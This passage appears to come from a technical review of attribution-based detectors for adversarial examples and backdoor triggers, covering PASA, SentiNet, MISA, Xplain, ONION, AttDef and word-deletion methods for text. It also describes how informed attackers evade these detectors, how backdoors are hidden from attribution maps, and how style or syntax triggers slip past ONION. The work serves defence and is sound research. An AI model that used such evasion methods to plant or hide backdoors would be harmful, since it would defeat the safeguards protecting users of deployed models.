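The comparison also doesn't show that PASA is better than ML-LOO. Bhusal and colleagues tested a rival they call U-LOO, for unsupervised leave-one-out, which had an average AUC of 0.51 on the CIFAR-10 VGG network. Despite its name, U-LOO doesn't use leave-one-out scores. It measures the interquartile range of integrated gradients and ignores the hidden layers. They had sensible reasons for choosing this version, which needs no adversarial examples for training and uses the same attribution method as PASA. But Yang and colleagues had already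 found that integrated gradients worked less well than leave-one-out scores, and their full detector, ML-LOO, depends on hidden layers.

PASA needs much less computation than ML-LOO because it uses only two integrated-gradients maps per image, while ML-LOO runs the network thousands of times. In Bhusal and colleagues' measurements, PASA took 15.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.5 for feature squeezing, 5.1 for TWS and 0.7 for MagNet. U-LOO took 54 milliseconds even though it needs only one map per image, perhaps because it was implemented differently.

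### The informed attacker

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against informed attackers on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where it had performed best. They modified PGD so that the adversarial image would also resemble the original in its attribution map, its logits or both. The network misclassified all 1,000 adversarial images in each test.

| Attack | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 0.065 |
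| Also matches the attribution map | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Also matches the logits | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Matches both | 0.69 | 28.33 |

The average size of the changes to the images grew only slightly, from 2.6 to between 2.7 and 2.8. Bhusal and colleagues call the remaining performance competitive and stress that the strongest attack takes over 400 times as long as ordinary PGD. But that is half a minute per image, which would discourage only an attacker who needs a great many images. The attack on the logits takes a third of a second and causes most of the drop in detection performance.

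Bhusal and colleagues ran the other detectors on the same images, and PASA still had the highest AUC. MagNet's AUC, for example, fell from 0.91 to 0.51. But PASA's AUC of 0.69 is weak for a security tool, and they don't report how many of these images PASA would catch at a low false positive rate.

A better attack might lower the AUC further. PASA measures how an image reacts to noise, while these attacks were designed to match the original image's noise-free attribution map and logits. Matching is also hard, because the original's logits favour the correct label and the attacker needs a wrong one. The attribution maps overlapped by only 43%. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that integrated gradients is hard to imitate, but an attacker only needs an adversarial image that reacts to noise about as much as normal images do. Bhusal and colleagues cite a precedent in which adversarial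 images got past an earlier detector that also relied on noise.

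## MISA, which looks for backdoor triggers in images

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants one trigger to produce the same label in any image, so the network must respond to the trigger strongly enough to override the rest of the image. If the trigger is a sticker in the corner of a photograph, the attribution scores should gather in that corner, where they rarely gather in normal photographs. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to detect triggers. It looks for unusual attribution maps, then checks whether the highest-scoring part of the image changes the labels of other images when pasted into them.

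There is some evidence that triggers concentrate attribution. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) found that a backdoor's effect depends on a few neurons, which have abnormally high attribution for the wrong decision when the trigger activates them. But an attribution method can still fail to find the trigger. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven methods on 36 ImageNet classifiers with backdoors, and only one could uncover the whole trigger. In one example, a yellow square in the corner of a photograph of a harvester made the network label it a tench, a kind of fish, but the attribution map highlighted the hay.

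Lin and colleagues also replaced the highlighted area with the original pixels and checked whether the correct label returned. On a VGG-16 network, with a 20-by-20 square trigger in the corner of the image, the label returned for 98% of images when LIME chose the area and 63% when Grad-CAM did. With a 60-by-60 square, the figures fell to 60% and 24%. On a ResNet-50, replacing the area Grad-CAM chose restored the label every time for the small square. A detector that relies on one of these methods can therefore work well on one network and miss the same trigger on another.

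### SentiNet, the forerunner

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) introduced the test that MISA later adopted, which cuts out the most influential region of an image and pastes it onto other images. SentiNet detects backdoor triggers as well as adversarial patches, which are printed or digital stickers that fool a network even if nobody tampered with its training.

To find the region, SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers:

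L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the grid of values that the layer computes for its k-th feature, and αₖ is the average gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that grid. SentiNet keeps the area where L exceeds 15% of its maximum. This area may include ordinary objects as well as the trigger, so SentiNet also runs the network on separate segments of the image. It then finds the two other classes that the network predicts most confidently and subtracts their maps.

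SentiNet then pastes what remains onto 100 normal images and counts how many the network gives the suspicious label. Because a large region could change labels just by covering the original object, SentiNet repeats the test with the region's content replaced by random noise and records the network's confidence. A trigger should change many labels, while a noise patch of the same size should leave the network fairly confident. SentiNet learns the usual combinations of these two numbers from normal images and flags an input that falls too far outside them.

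| Network | Attack | Attacks detected | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Backdoor added by changing the weights | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs | Backdoor from poisoned training data | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Printed patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The detection rates cover only images that fooled the network. Chou and colleagues give an overall average of 96.22%, but this includes the face recognition network twice, once for each of two noise patterns, and leaves out the printed patch. They attribute the weaker result for road signs to coarser maps, which include more of the surroundings. SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image, too slow for a self-driving car.

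Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet against informed attackers. Patches optimised to fool the network and avoid Grad-CAM achieved both only about 10% of the time, because hiding a patch from Grad-CAM also weakened its effect on the label. Very large patches were a greater problem, as some that covered more than about 35% of the image fell below SentiNet's threshold and still fooled the network 90% of the time. These experiments used adversarial patches on an honestly trained network, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who can also shape the network during training.

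### How MISA works

SentiNet looks only for compact regions of the image. MISA can also examine the values inside the network, where a pattern spread over the whole image may show up as a few strong features.

Kiourti and colleagues define a misattribution in terms of a set of features f, which may be the pixels or the outputs of a hidden layer. The attribution maps of clean, labelled inputs over these features follow some distribution P. An input's map is a misattribution if it does not come from P. This covers any unusual map, including that of a strange but harmless photograph, so they add a condition for triggers. The network must keep its label y even after other images' values replace the features with low attribution:

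P(F(x with its low-attribution features replaced) = y) ≥ 1 − ε

Here F(x) is the predicted label and ε is a small number. A sticker that triggers the backdoor in any image meets this condition, because the rest of the image hardly affects the predicted label.

MISA applies the definition in three stages:

1. It computes an attribution map for the predicted label. The paper describes integrated gradients, but the experiments used DeepSHAP, a faster way to approximate Shapley values.
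2. It passes the map to a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the range of normal examples and flags whatever falls outside. Kiourti and colleagues trained it on about 8,000 to 10,000 maps of normal images per network.
3. If the map looks unusual, MISA extracts the features whose scores exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations. It pastes their values into 100 normal images that have other labels, and flags the input if at least half of them switch to the suspicious label.

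The extraction rule favours small triggers. Suppose a share q of the pixels belongs to the trigger, each with a score of a, and all other pixels score zero. The mean is then qa and the standard deviation is a√(q(1 − q)), so the trigger's pixels pass only if

a > qa + 2a√(q(1 − q))

which simplifies to q < 1/5. A 3-by-3 trigger covers about 1% of a 28-by-28 digit and passes easily. A colour filter changes every pixel, and if its scores are spread evenly, none of them stands out. Real scores are less tidy, but this is a good reason to look at hidden layers as well.

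### Results across types of trigger

Kiourti and colleagues trained 409 networks with backdoors on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They kept only networks in which the trigger worked about 90% of the time or more. The triggers were compact patches, groups of 9 to 16 scattered pixels, faint noise over the whole image, Instagram filters, or "smooth" patterns that change gradually across the image.

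| Trigger | Detected from pixels | Detected from hidden layers | Normal images flagged from pixels | Normal images flagged from hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% | 2.9% | 12.1% |
| 8-by-8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% | 1.6% | 13.4% |
| Noise | 85.4% | 89.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% |
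| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| Smooth pattern | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| No backdoor | n/a | n/a | 2.8% | 14.7% |

MISA misses almost every filter and smooth-pattern trigger when it uses pixel maps, but catches at least 94% of each type when it uses hidden-layer maps. Using hidden layers also raises the false positive rate from a few percent to between 9% and 22%. MISA flags about 15% of normal images even on networks with no backdoor, so frequent alarms don't show that a network has one.

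The pasting test probably causes many of these false alarms. In a late layer, the strongest features of an ordinary image of a trainer may carry most of the network's evidence for "trainer". Pasting them into the hidden values for a coat could change the label as a trigger would. In a separate test on Fashion MNIST, the false positive rate was 0% with pixels and 25.4% with the last layer, which fits this explanation.

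Across all its networks, MISA had an AUC of 0.96. Kiourti and colleagues compared it with STRIP, a detector that blends the input with other images and becomes suspicious if the label stays the same too often. For triggers in a fixed position or covering the whole image, the average results at each detector's recommended threshold were:

| Dataset | Detected by STRIP | Flagged in error by STRIP | Detected by MISA | Flagged in error by MISA |
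|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49.8% | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 71.9% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 3.0% | 98.6% | 15.0% |
| GTSRB | 26.2% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 18.7% |

MISA is clearly better than STRIP on MNIST, where it detects more triggers with fewer false alarms. On the other datasets, it detects more triggers but also flags far more normal images, so the thresholds aren't comparable. Kiourti and colleagues report that STRIP still does worse when its threshold is raised, partly because blending two images can obscure the trigger. MISA's detection rate also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points on MNIST, so it must have done badly on some of them.

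The average false positive rate was 15.5%, so if 1 image in 1,000 carried a trigger, only about 1 in 160 of the images MISA flagged would have one. On MNIST, where the false positive rate was much lower, about 1 in 7 would. MISA takes 93 to 290 milliseconds per image, around 91 times as long as classification alone.

### Which stage does the detecting

MISA distinguishes triggered images from normal ones mostly through the pasting test, although its name suggests that it relies on unusual attribution maps. The second stage is set so loosely that it flags about 71% of normal images, and in one test on CIFAR-10 pixels it flagged all of them. When Kiourti and colleagues removed this stage for 23 traffic-sign networks, the detection rate rose from 97.8% to 99.4% and the false positive rate from 12.7% to 19.1%. The stage thus removes about a third of the false alarms, and MISA uses the attribution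 scores mainly to choose what to paste.

MISA's reported false positive rate also seems inconsistent with how it combines layers. The published algorithm checks one layer after another and flags the image as soon as any layer fails both tests, so its false positive rate should be at least as high as that of the worst single layer. In a test of individual layers on 23 traffic-sign networks, one layer flagged 39% of normal images, yet the full detector's reported rate on that dataset is 18.7%, with little variation between networks. Unless the settings differed, the main results probably come from only some of the layers.

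The choice of layer matters because MISA detected 98.9% of triggers in the traffic-sign networks at layer 12 but 0.2% at layer 20. Kiourti and colleagues assume that the defender has no images with the trigger, so the defender couldn't measure which layer works best. Checking every layer avoids the choice but could raise the false positive rate to 39% or more.

### The objections in *Xplain*

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Xplain* that integrated gradients and related methods, which add up gradients along a path, score features separately and so miss associations between the trigger and the rest of the image. In their example, a patch in the top right corner changes a picture's label from "tree" to "forest", but the same patch in the bottom right corner has no effect. They say the older methods still treat the moved patch as important.

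They also object that the scores depend on the reference value. With a black reference, for example, a black pixel always scores zero, even if it is part of the trigger. The same problem can affect MISA, which used a black reference on three of its four datasets. Kiourti and colleagues found that the black reference made grey triggers harder to recover in some positions.

Kumari and colleagues' alternative, Xplain, adds noise to the path and includes the reference a second time:

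g(x) = x + N × x

p = x′ + α(x′ + α(x − x′ + g(x)))

Xplainᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(p)/∂xᵢ dα

N is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in integrated gradients. The noise is meant to keep the output from levelling off along the path, which would make the gradients vanish. The extra reference is meant to make the result independent of the choice of reference.

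The formula doesn't achieve that independence, because it still multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel with a black reference scores zero. The path is also odd, because with a black reference and the noise at its average of zero, p equals 2α²x and ends at 2x, an image twice as bright as the input. Kumari and colleagues say the scores add up to F(p) − F(x′), with p at the end of the path. For F(x) = x, that would be 2x, but the gradient is 1 everywhere, so the score is only x.

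Xplain may still produce better maps in practice. Kumari and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients and three newer path methods on three ImageNet networks. In the insertion test, they started with a blurred image and restored the highest-scoring pixels first, so a higher result is better. In the deletion test, they removed those pixels first, so a lower result is better.

| Network | Integrated gradients, insertion | Xplain, insertion | Integrated gradients, deletion | Xplain, deletion |
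|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.7% | 27.6% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.6% | 55.9% | 23.4% | 10.7% |

On two other measures, Xplain came first in all twelve comparisons, though once by only 0.1 points. Both measure how well a method ranks pixels in general, not how often it finds a trigger.

The trigger experiments are more relevant, but their results are mostly pictures of attribution maps. In one experiment, a network learned to ignore a decoy patch and respond to a second patch. With small patches, the decoy produced the attacker's label in 0.02% of images, and the real trigger produced it in 98.35%. When both were present, the methods other than Xplain gave the decoy too much importance. In another experiment, each patch alone produced the attacker's label in about 2% to 3% of images, and the two together produced it in 98.94%.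 Kumari and colleagues report that only Xplain handled both cases correctly, but they give no detection or false positive rates.

An extra decoy in the extracted region should do MISA little harm, because the region still contains the real trigger and so changes other images' labels. If the trigger needs two patches and the map finds only one, pasting that patch onto other images will not change their labels, and MISA will treat the image as clean. A more complete map would fix this. It would not help with the patch that works only beside a tree, because even a perfectly extracted trigger would have no effect on most other images. Both SentiNet and MISA assume that a trigger works almost anywhere. Backdoor triggers can also be arrangements of several objects, and *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that attribution maps failed to reveal such triggers in object detectors.

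### Backdoors hidden from explanations

Someone who controls a model's training can make its attribution maps look normal even when a trigger has changed the label, as *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) and *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) describe. A defender who did not train the model can therefore be suspicious of an unusual map, but can't take a normal one as evidence that the input is safe.

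Kiourti and colleagues leave this attacker out of their experiments. They assume that the attacker can poison only a small share of the training data, and they expect that hiding the trigger would require control over the whole training process and slow it down considerably. But they justify the defender's full access to the network by pointing to outsourced training, where the supplier has this control. They also argue that the pasting test would still catch a hidden trigger, since the trigger has to work in many images. That holds only if the high scores fall on the trigger, because otherwise MISA tests a harmless part of the image.

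They also argue that attribution scores are hard to optimise against because computing them isn't differentiable. Bhusal and colleagues' attack on PASA, which matched integrated-gradients maps closely enough to weaken the detector, suggests this is a weak obstacle.

A defender can check for a trigger without using gradients by masking parts of the image. If the trigger alone caused the label, covering all of it should remove that label, whatever the attribution map looks like. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) uses masking to protect pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers for other systems to use. While the trigger is visible, it dominates these numbers, so masking other parts of the image has little effect, whereas the numbers for a normal image depend on many features. The same reasoning applies to triggers blended into the whole picture, since masking part of such a trigger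 hardly weakens it.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, concludes that blended and invisible triggers are substantially harder to detect than patches because they leave only subtle traces in the pixels. Most of the seven image attacks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) alter the whole picture, so a detector that finds only patches would miss much of what researchers now test. Attribution is more reliable when another method has already flagged a possible attack and the trigger is a single word. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), it ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases.

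## Deleting one word at a time to find triggers and attacks in text

A trigger can be a single word inserted into a text, and a defender can search for it by deleting each word in turn and measuring what changes. ONION uses a separate language model to measure how natural the remaining text is. The word-level differential reaction measures how the classifier's output changes. AttDef also scores words by their effect on the classifier, but it computes all the scores at once before removing any words. The choice of measurement matters because ONION can miss a trigger that reads naturally or flag an odd word that is harmless.

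### ONION and perplexity

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that an inserted trigger usually makes a sentence less fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model gives the text a high probability. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = [p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

Each factor is the probability that the language model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The suspicion score of a word is the fall in perplexity after its deletion:

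fᵢ = PPL(text) − PPL(text without wᵢ)

The sentence "The acting was cf superb" contains the nonsense trigger "cf". Suppose the language model gives the five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.2, 0.00001 and 0.001. Their product is 2 × 10⁻¹², so the perplexity is 219. Without "cf", the word "superb" follows "was", and its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

| Word deleted | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
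|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | n/a |
| acting | 1,000 | −781 |
| cf | 27 | 192 |
| superb | 150 | 69 |

Deleting "acting" leaves the ungrammatical "The was", so the perplexity rises. "Superb" gets a positive score because it is fairly rare. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and gives the rest to the classifier. With a threshold of 100, it would remove only "cf".

Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 as the language model and set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on normal text. ONION scores the words without using the classifier. It therefore works even if the defender can't look inside the classifier, but it can't distinguish a trigger from a harmless word that is out of place. For example, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen" from one film review.

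Qi and colleagues tested ONION on short film reviews (SST-2), tweets that may be offensive (OffensEval) and news articles on four topics (AG News). The classifiers were a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a pretrained language model. On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate, the share of triggered texts that get the attacker's label, by 56 percentage points. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.99 points. The table shows the attack success rates against BERT with ONION, measured straight after planting the backdoor. Without ONION, they were between 93% and 100%.

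| Dataset | Rare nonsense words | Medium-frequency words | Common words | "I watched this 3D movie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 38% | 33% | 39% | 76% |
| OffensEval | 53% | 23% | 23% | 59% |
| AG News | 52% | 13% | 13% | 37% |

In the tweets and news articles, rare trigger words were harder for ONION to stop than common ones, even though it has a reputation for catching rare words easily, which *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats. This may be because each text contained three or five trigger words. A nonsense word has no other use, so the classifier may learn to react to it so strongly that the attack works even if ONION removes all but one of them.

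Each film review contained only one trigger word. ONION removed it from 690 of 912 reviews, and the attack then succeeded on 18% of those. It succeeded on all 222 reviews where the trigger remained. Some of the 18% are probably ordinary mistakes, since the same classifier mislabelled about 9% of normal reviews. Most of the attacks that succeeded despite ONION did so because it missed the trigger.

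ONION repairs texts instead of flagging them, but the same experiment suggests how well it would work as a detector. If it flagged every review from which it deleted a word, it would flag 78% of the triggered reviews and 29% of the normal ones. That false positive rate would be far too high for a detector, but it is tolerable for repair because removing a word seldom changes the label.

The loss of accuracy may be larger than the 0.93 points in the paper's main results, though. For the same experiment, Qi and colleagues also break down accuracy by the number of words removed from normal reviews, and those figures work out to 87.8% overall, about three points below the accuracy without ONION.

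### AttDef and triggers that read naturally

Deleting one word from the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie" does little to lower the perplexity, because the sentence is fluent. But for the attack to work, the sentence must strongly affect the classifier's output. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this dependence to find the trigger.

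Li and colleagues' method, AttDef, first runs a rough check with ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a text. If ELECTRA finds no such word, the text goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, AttDef computes an attribution score for each word by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the predicted class's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. AttDef then replaces every word whose score is above a threshold with a mask token and runs the classifier again. Li and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that reduced accuracy on normal text by at most two points.

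They compared AttDef with ONION on BERT, using much the same triggers as Qi and colleagues. They also added IMDb, a collection of long film reviews. Each result is an average over four attacks, and the first two columns of results show how far the attack success rate fell.

| Dataset | Words per text | ONION, fall | AttDef, fall | ONION, accuracy lost | AttDef, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
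| SST-2 | 19 | 44.9 | 50.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Tweets | 25 | 63.5 | 24.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| AG News | 32 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| IMDb | 228 | 0.1 | 51.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

AttDef averages 48.3 points overall and ONION averages 44.4, but AttDef leads only because of its results on IMDb. On the other three datasets, ONION averages 59 points and AttDef 47. The results for the trigger sentence are better evidence for attribution. AttDef lowered that attack's success rate by an average of 50 points across the four datasets, compared with 20 for ONION.

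ELECTRA's check limits this advantage because a natural trigger can pass it. On AG News, ELECTRA flagged only 61% of the texts containing the trigger sentence, so AttDef could not stop the rest. AttDef lowered the attack's success rate by 59 points, close to the most it could. Li and colleagues keep the check because it helps preserve accuracy on normal text. Without it, AttDef lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 7.4 points instead of 1.8. On IMDb, the check made little difference because ELECTRA flagged 93% of normal reviews.

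ONION fails on IMDb because perplexity averages over the whole text. Inserting a word with a probability of 0.00001 into a 231-word review with a perplexity of 27 raises the perplexity only to about 28. In the five-word example, "cf" raised it from 27 to 219.

A lower threshold might still have helped. Li and colleagues' rule allowed ONION to reduce accuracy by two points, but it reduced accuracy on IMDb by only 0.3, so it can't have deleted many words that mattered. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, found very different attack success rates on the same dataset, only 14% to 19% after ONION. They don't say how they set ONION's threshold or how many triggers each review contained, and either could explain the difference.

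Das and colleagues also proposed a detector of their own, X-GRAAD, which combines two signals for each word k:

scoreₖ = (Aₖ − Ā) × (Gₖ/Ḡ)

Aₖ is the total attention the word receives from all the words in the text, and Gₖ is the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the word's vector. Ā and Ḡ are the averages over the text. If the highest-scoring word in a text exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD changes one or two of its characters so that it no longer matches the trigger. On BERT, this lowered the attack success rate to zero for all three attacks on SST-2, IMDb and AG News, while ONION left it at 3% to 18%. However, Das and colleagues assume that the attacker uses short, rare words, which should be the triggers that stand out most.

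AttDef and X-GRAAD need access to the classifier's internals, but AttDef takes less computation than ONION, which reruns its language model for each deleted word. Li and colleagues measured AttDef as about four to seven times as fast as ONION.

### The word-level differential reaction

An attacker who hasn't planted a backdoor can still fool a classifier by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector for these adversarial examples. They replace each word in turn with an "unknown word" token and record the lead that the predicted class y* still has over its nearest rival:

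WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y* − max f(x without xᵢ)_y, over all classes y ≠ y*

Here f gives the classifier's logits. A negative value means that the label changes when the word is missing.

In one example, an attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly" in a negative film review, and the classifier labelled the altered review positive.

| Word removed | Lead in the original review | Lead in the altered review |
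|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either replacement word from the altered review restores the negative label, while the original review stays negative even without "worst". Removing "absolutely", which the attack didn't change, from the altered review cuts the lead from 4.02 to 0.79. The altered review therefore seems to lie near the decision boundary, like many of the images that ML-LOO detects. The method may miss attacks that go further past the boundary.

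The detector receives the values for all the words in a text, sorted by size. Mosca and colleagues trained the detector with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on 1,500 normal IMDb reviews and 1,500 altered by an attack called PWWS. They tested it on other classifiers, datasets and attacks without retraining. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct. FGWS is an earlier detector that looks for rare words an attacker may have swapped in.

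| Classifier | Dataset | Attack | Attacks detected | F1 | F1 of FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IMDb | PWWS | 94.2% | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| LSTM | IMDb | PWWS | 86.8% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | PWWS | 96.1% | 93.1 | 89.5 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | BAE | 96.3% | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| BERT | Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 97.5% | 95.9 | 90.5 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 85.1% | 74.1 | 78.9 |
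| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 82.2% | 68.5 | 29.4 |

The detector transfers well except to the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews. FGWS does badly against BAE, whose replacement words fit their context and so needn't be rare. The differential reaction works better against BAE because it depends on how a word affects the label, not on how common the word is.

The detector doesn't change the text, so the classifier's accuracy is unaffected, but false alarms are common. In one test on IMDb, it caught 95.2% of attacks and flagged 10.5% of normal reviews. If 1 review in 1,000 were an attack, about 1 flag in 110 would be correct. Mosca and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold where missed attacks would be disastrous, especially if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. At their lowest threshold, the detector catches 98.4% of attacks and flags 17.7% of normal reviews, so only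 about 1 flag in 180 would be correct at the same attack rate. Lowering the threshold therefore makes sense only if checking a flag takes almost no effort.

Later researchers got conflicting results with the method. *Alert-ME* (2023) reports an average accuracy of at most 75%, on the attacks that the method detected most easily. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) reports accuracy and F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.97 on AG News and IMDb. Both papers proposed competing detectors, so there was no incentive to overstate this method's performance. The higher scores came after adjusting the method's design and settings to maximize its performance, which suggests that it needs careful tuning.

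Deleting one word at a time also requires running the classifier once for each word, or more than 200 times for a typical IMDb review. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes GradMask, which avoids this by using gradients to choose the important words. It then masks those words and measures the change in the classifier's confidence.

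### Triggers and attacks that use several words

Deleting one word can fail to expose an attack that uses several words, because leave-one-out scores miss redundant features. ONION can in principle remove several words from a text, but it scores them one at a time. This left an attack success rate of 76% on SST-2 when the trigger was a sentence.

Removing only part of a trigger can also leave a working trigger in the training data. Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean the poisoned training set before training BERT on it. This lowered the attack success rate by 87 points when the triggers were single nonsense words, but by only 3 points when the trigger was a sentence, because the classifier learned to treat the leftover words as the trigger.

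Attribution has a related weakness, because it may divide the credit among several triggers. After AttDef did badly on tweets, Li and colleagues tested this by using one trigger per tweet instead of three. AttDef then lowered the attack success rate by 61 points, up from 24. They still blame the poor result mainly on unreliable scores for rare words in informal language, because AttDef worked against several triggers in AG News and IMDb. But the number of triggers clearly matters a good deal, since changing it improved the result so much on the same kind of text. Some other weakness must also be involved, because ONION lowered the success rate by 69 points with one trigger.

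Word deletion has the same limit when the model writes a response instead of choosing a label. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a defence that deletes words from a prompt and measures how much the response changes. This defence works only for single-word triggers. Deleting whole passages would cover longer triggers, but the defender would have to decide where each passage begins and ends.

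Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, mask several suspicious words at once. Like AttDef, their detector uses a language model that has learned to spot replaced words. It masks the k most suspicious ones and computes

S = [f(x)_c − f(x with those words masked)_c]²

where c is the original predicted class and f now gives probabilities. If S exceeds a threshold, the text counts as adversarial. This takes only two runs of the classifier, however long the text is, and needs no access to its internals.

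Zhu and colleagues argue that importance scores are a poor way to find altered words, because an attacker chooses words that matter for the true label, while a defender can only measure what matters for the false label the attack produced. The argument is plausible, though "tough" and "silly" stood out under the false label in Mosca and colleagues' example. Zhu and colleagues' own approach depends on altered words being out of place, so it could miss replacements that fit the context perfectly. They report better results than earlier detectors against four word-replacement attacks, but their threat model doesn't include an attacker who knows about the detector.

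### Ordinary words that decide the label

The classification of a normal text can also depend on one word, as it often does for a one-line review. Mosca and colleagues attribute their detector's weak results on Rotten Tomatoes to this. Against the PWWS attack, the detection rate and F1 score together imply that the detector flagged more than a third of normal reviews.

Masking suspected triggers can reduce accuracy for the same reason. Li and colleagues applied AttDef to TextCNN, an older type of classifier whose predictions often depend on a single word. In this test, AttDef could also scan the poisoned training data for likely triggers to mask later. It lowered the attack success rate by 64 points but also lowered accuracy on normal text by 10 points. On BERT, the same procedure lowered the attack success rate by 80 points and reduced accuracy by only 2.9 points. Whether masking is safe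 therefore depends on how many words the classifier normally relies on.

Das and colleagues had to set X-GRAAD's threshold much lower for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. About 35% of normal texts would exceed it, compared with 5% for BERT. In one test on SST-2, accuracy was 81.5% with X-GRAAD and 92.4% with ONION, and the attack success rate was also slightly higher with X-GRAAD. *Probe before You Talk* notes that deleting a key word from a harmful request can greatly change a language model's response even if the request contains no trigger.

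Flagging a word only if it is both out of place and influential should prevent some of these errors. "Dreadful" may decide the label of a review, but it fits the sentence, so a detector that masks only out-of-place words would leave it alone. A misspelt name is out of place, but masking it is unlikely to change the label. However, an attacker can evade a detector that requires both conditions by choosing a trigger that fits its context.

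Some backdoors replace words with suitable alternatives. AttDef lowered the success rate of one such attack, LWS, by only 2.7 points from 92% on SST-2. Das and colleagues report that X-GRAAD lowered the success rate of LWS to zero on BERT, but they describe using rare words such as "cf" as triggers in their experiments. ONION also stopped most of their LWS attacks, which would be surprising if the replacements had been fluent. Their result may therefore be weak evidence of how well X-GRAAD handles natural word substitution.

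*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) raises the same concern about models that write code for computer chips. The trigger in a request can be an ordinary word such as "security", which a detector that looks for odd words may miss. The paper also found that ONION's success depended on the length of the request and how many words ONION removed.

### Style and syntax

Attackers have also moved from fixed words to triggers that vary from text to text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes one backdoor triggered by an unusual sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause, and another triggered by text in the style of the Bible or poetry. Removing one archaic word from a biblical paraphrase leaves the style intact. Every word may fit its neighbours, and the classifier may rely a little on each, so perplexity and attribution might not single out any word.

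*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) found ONION effective against inserted text but not against syntactic triggers. More recent tests on large language models had similar results. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), ONION reduced one attack's success rate on AG News to 25.75% with a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal text, but a backdoor triggered by emotional style still succeeded in 98.25% to 100% of cases at the same setting. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports that ONION flagged style triggers about as often as normal text.

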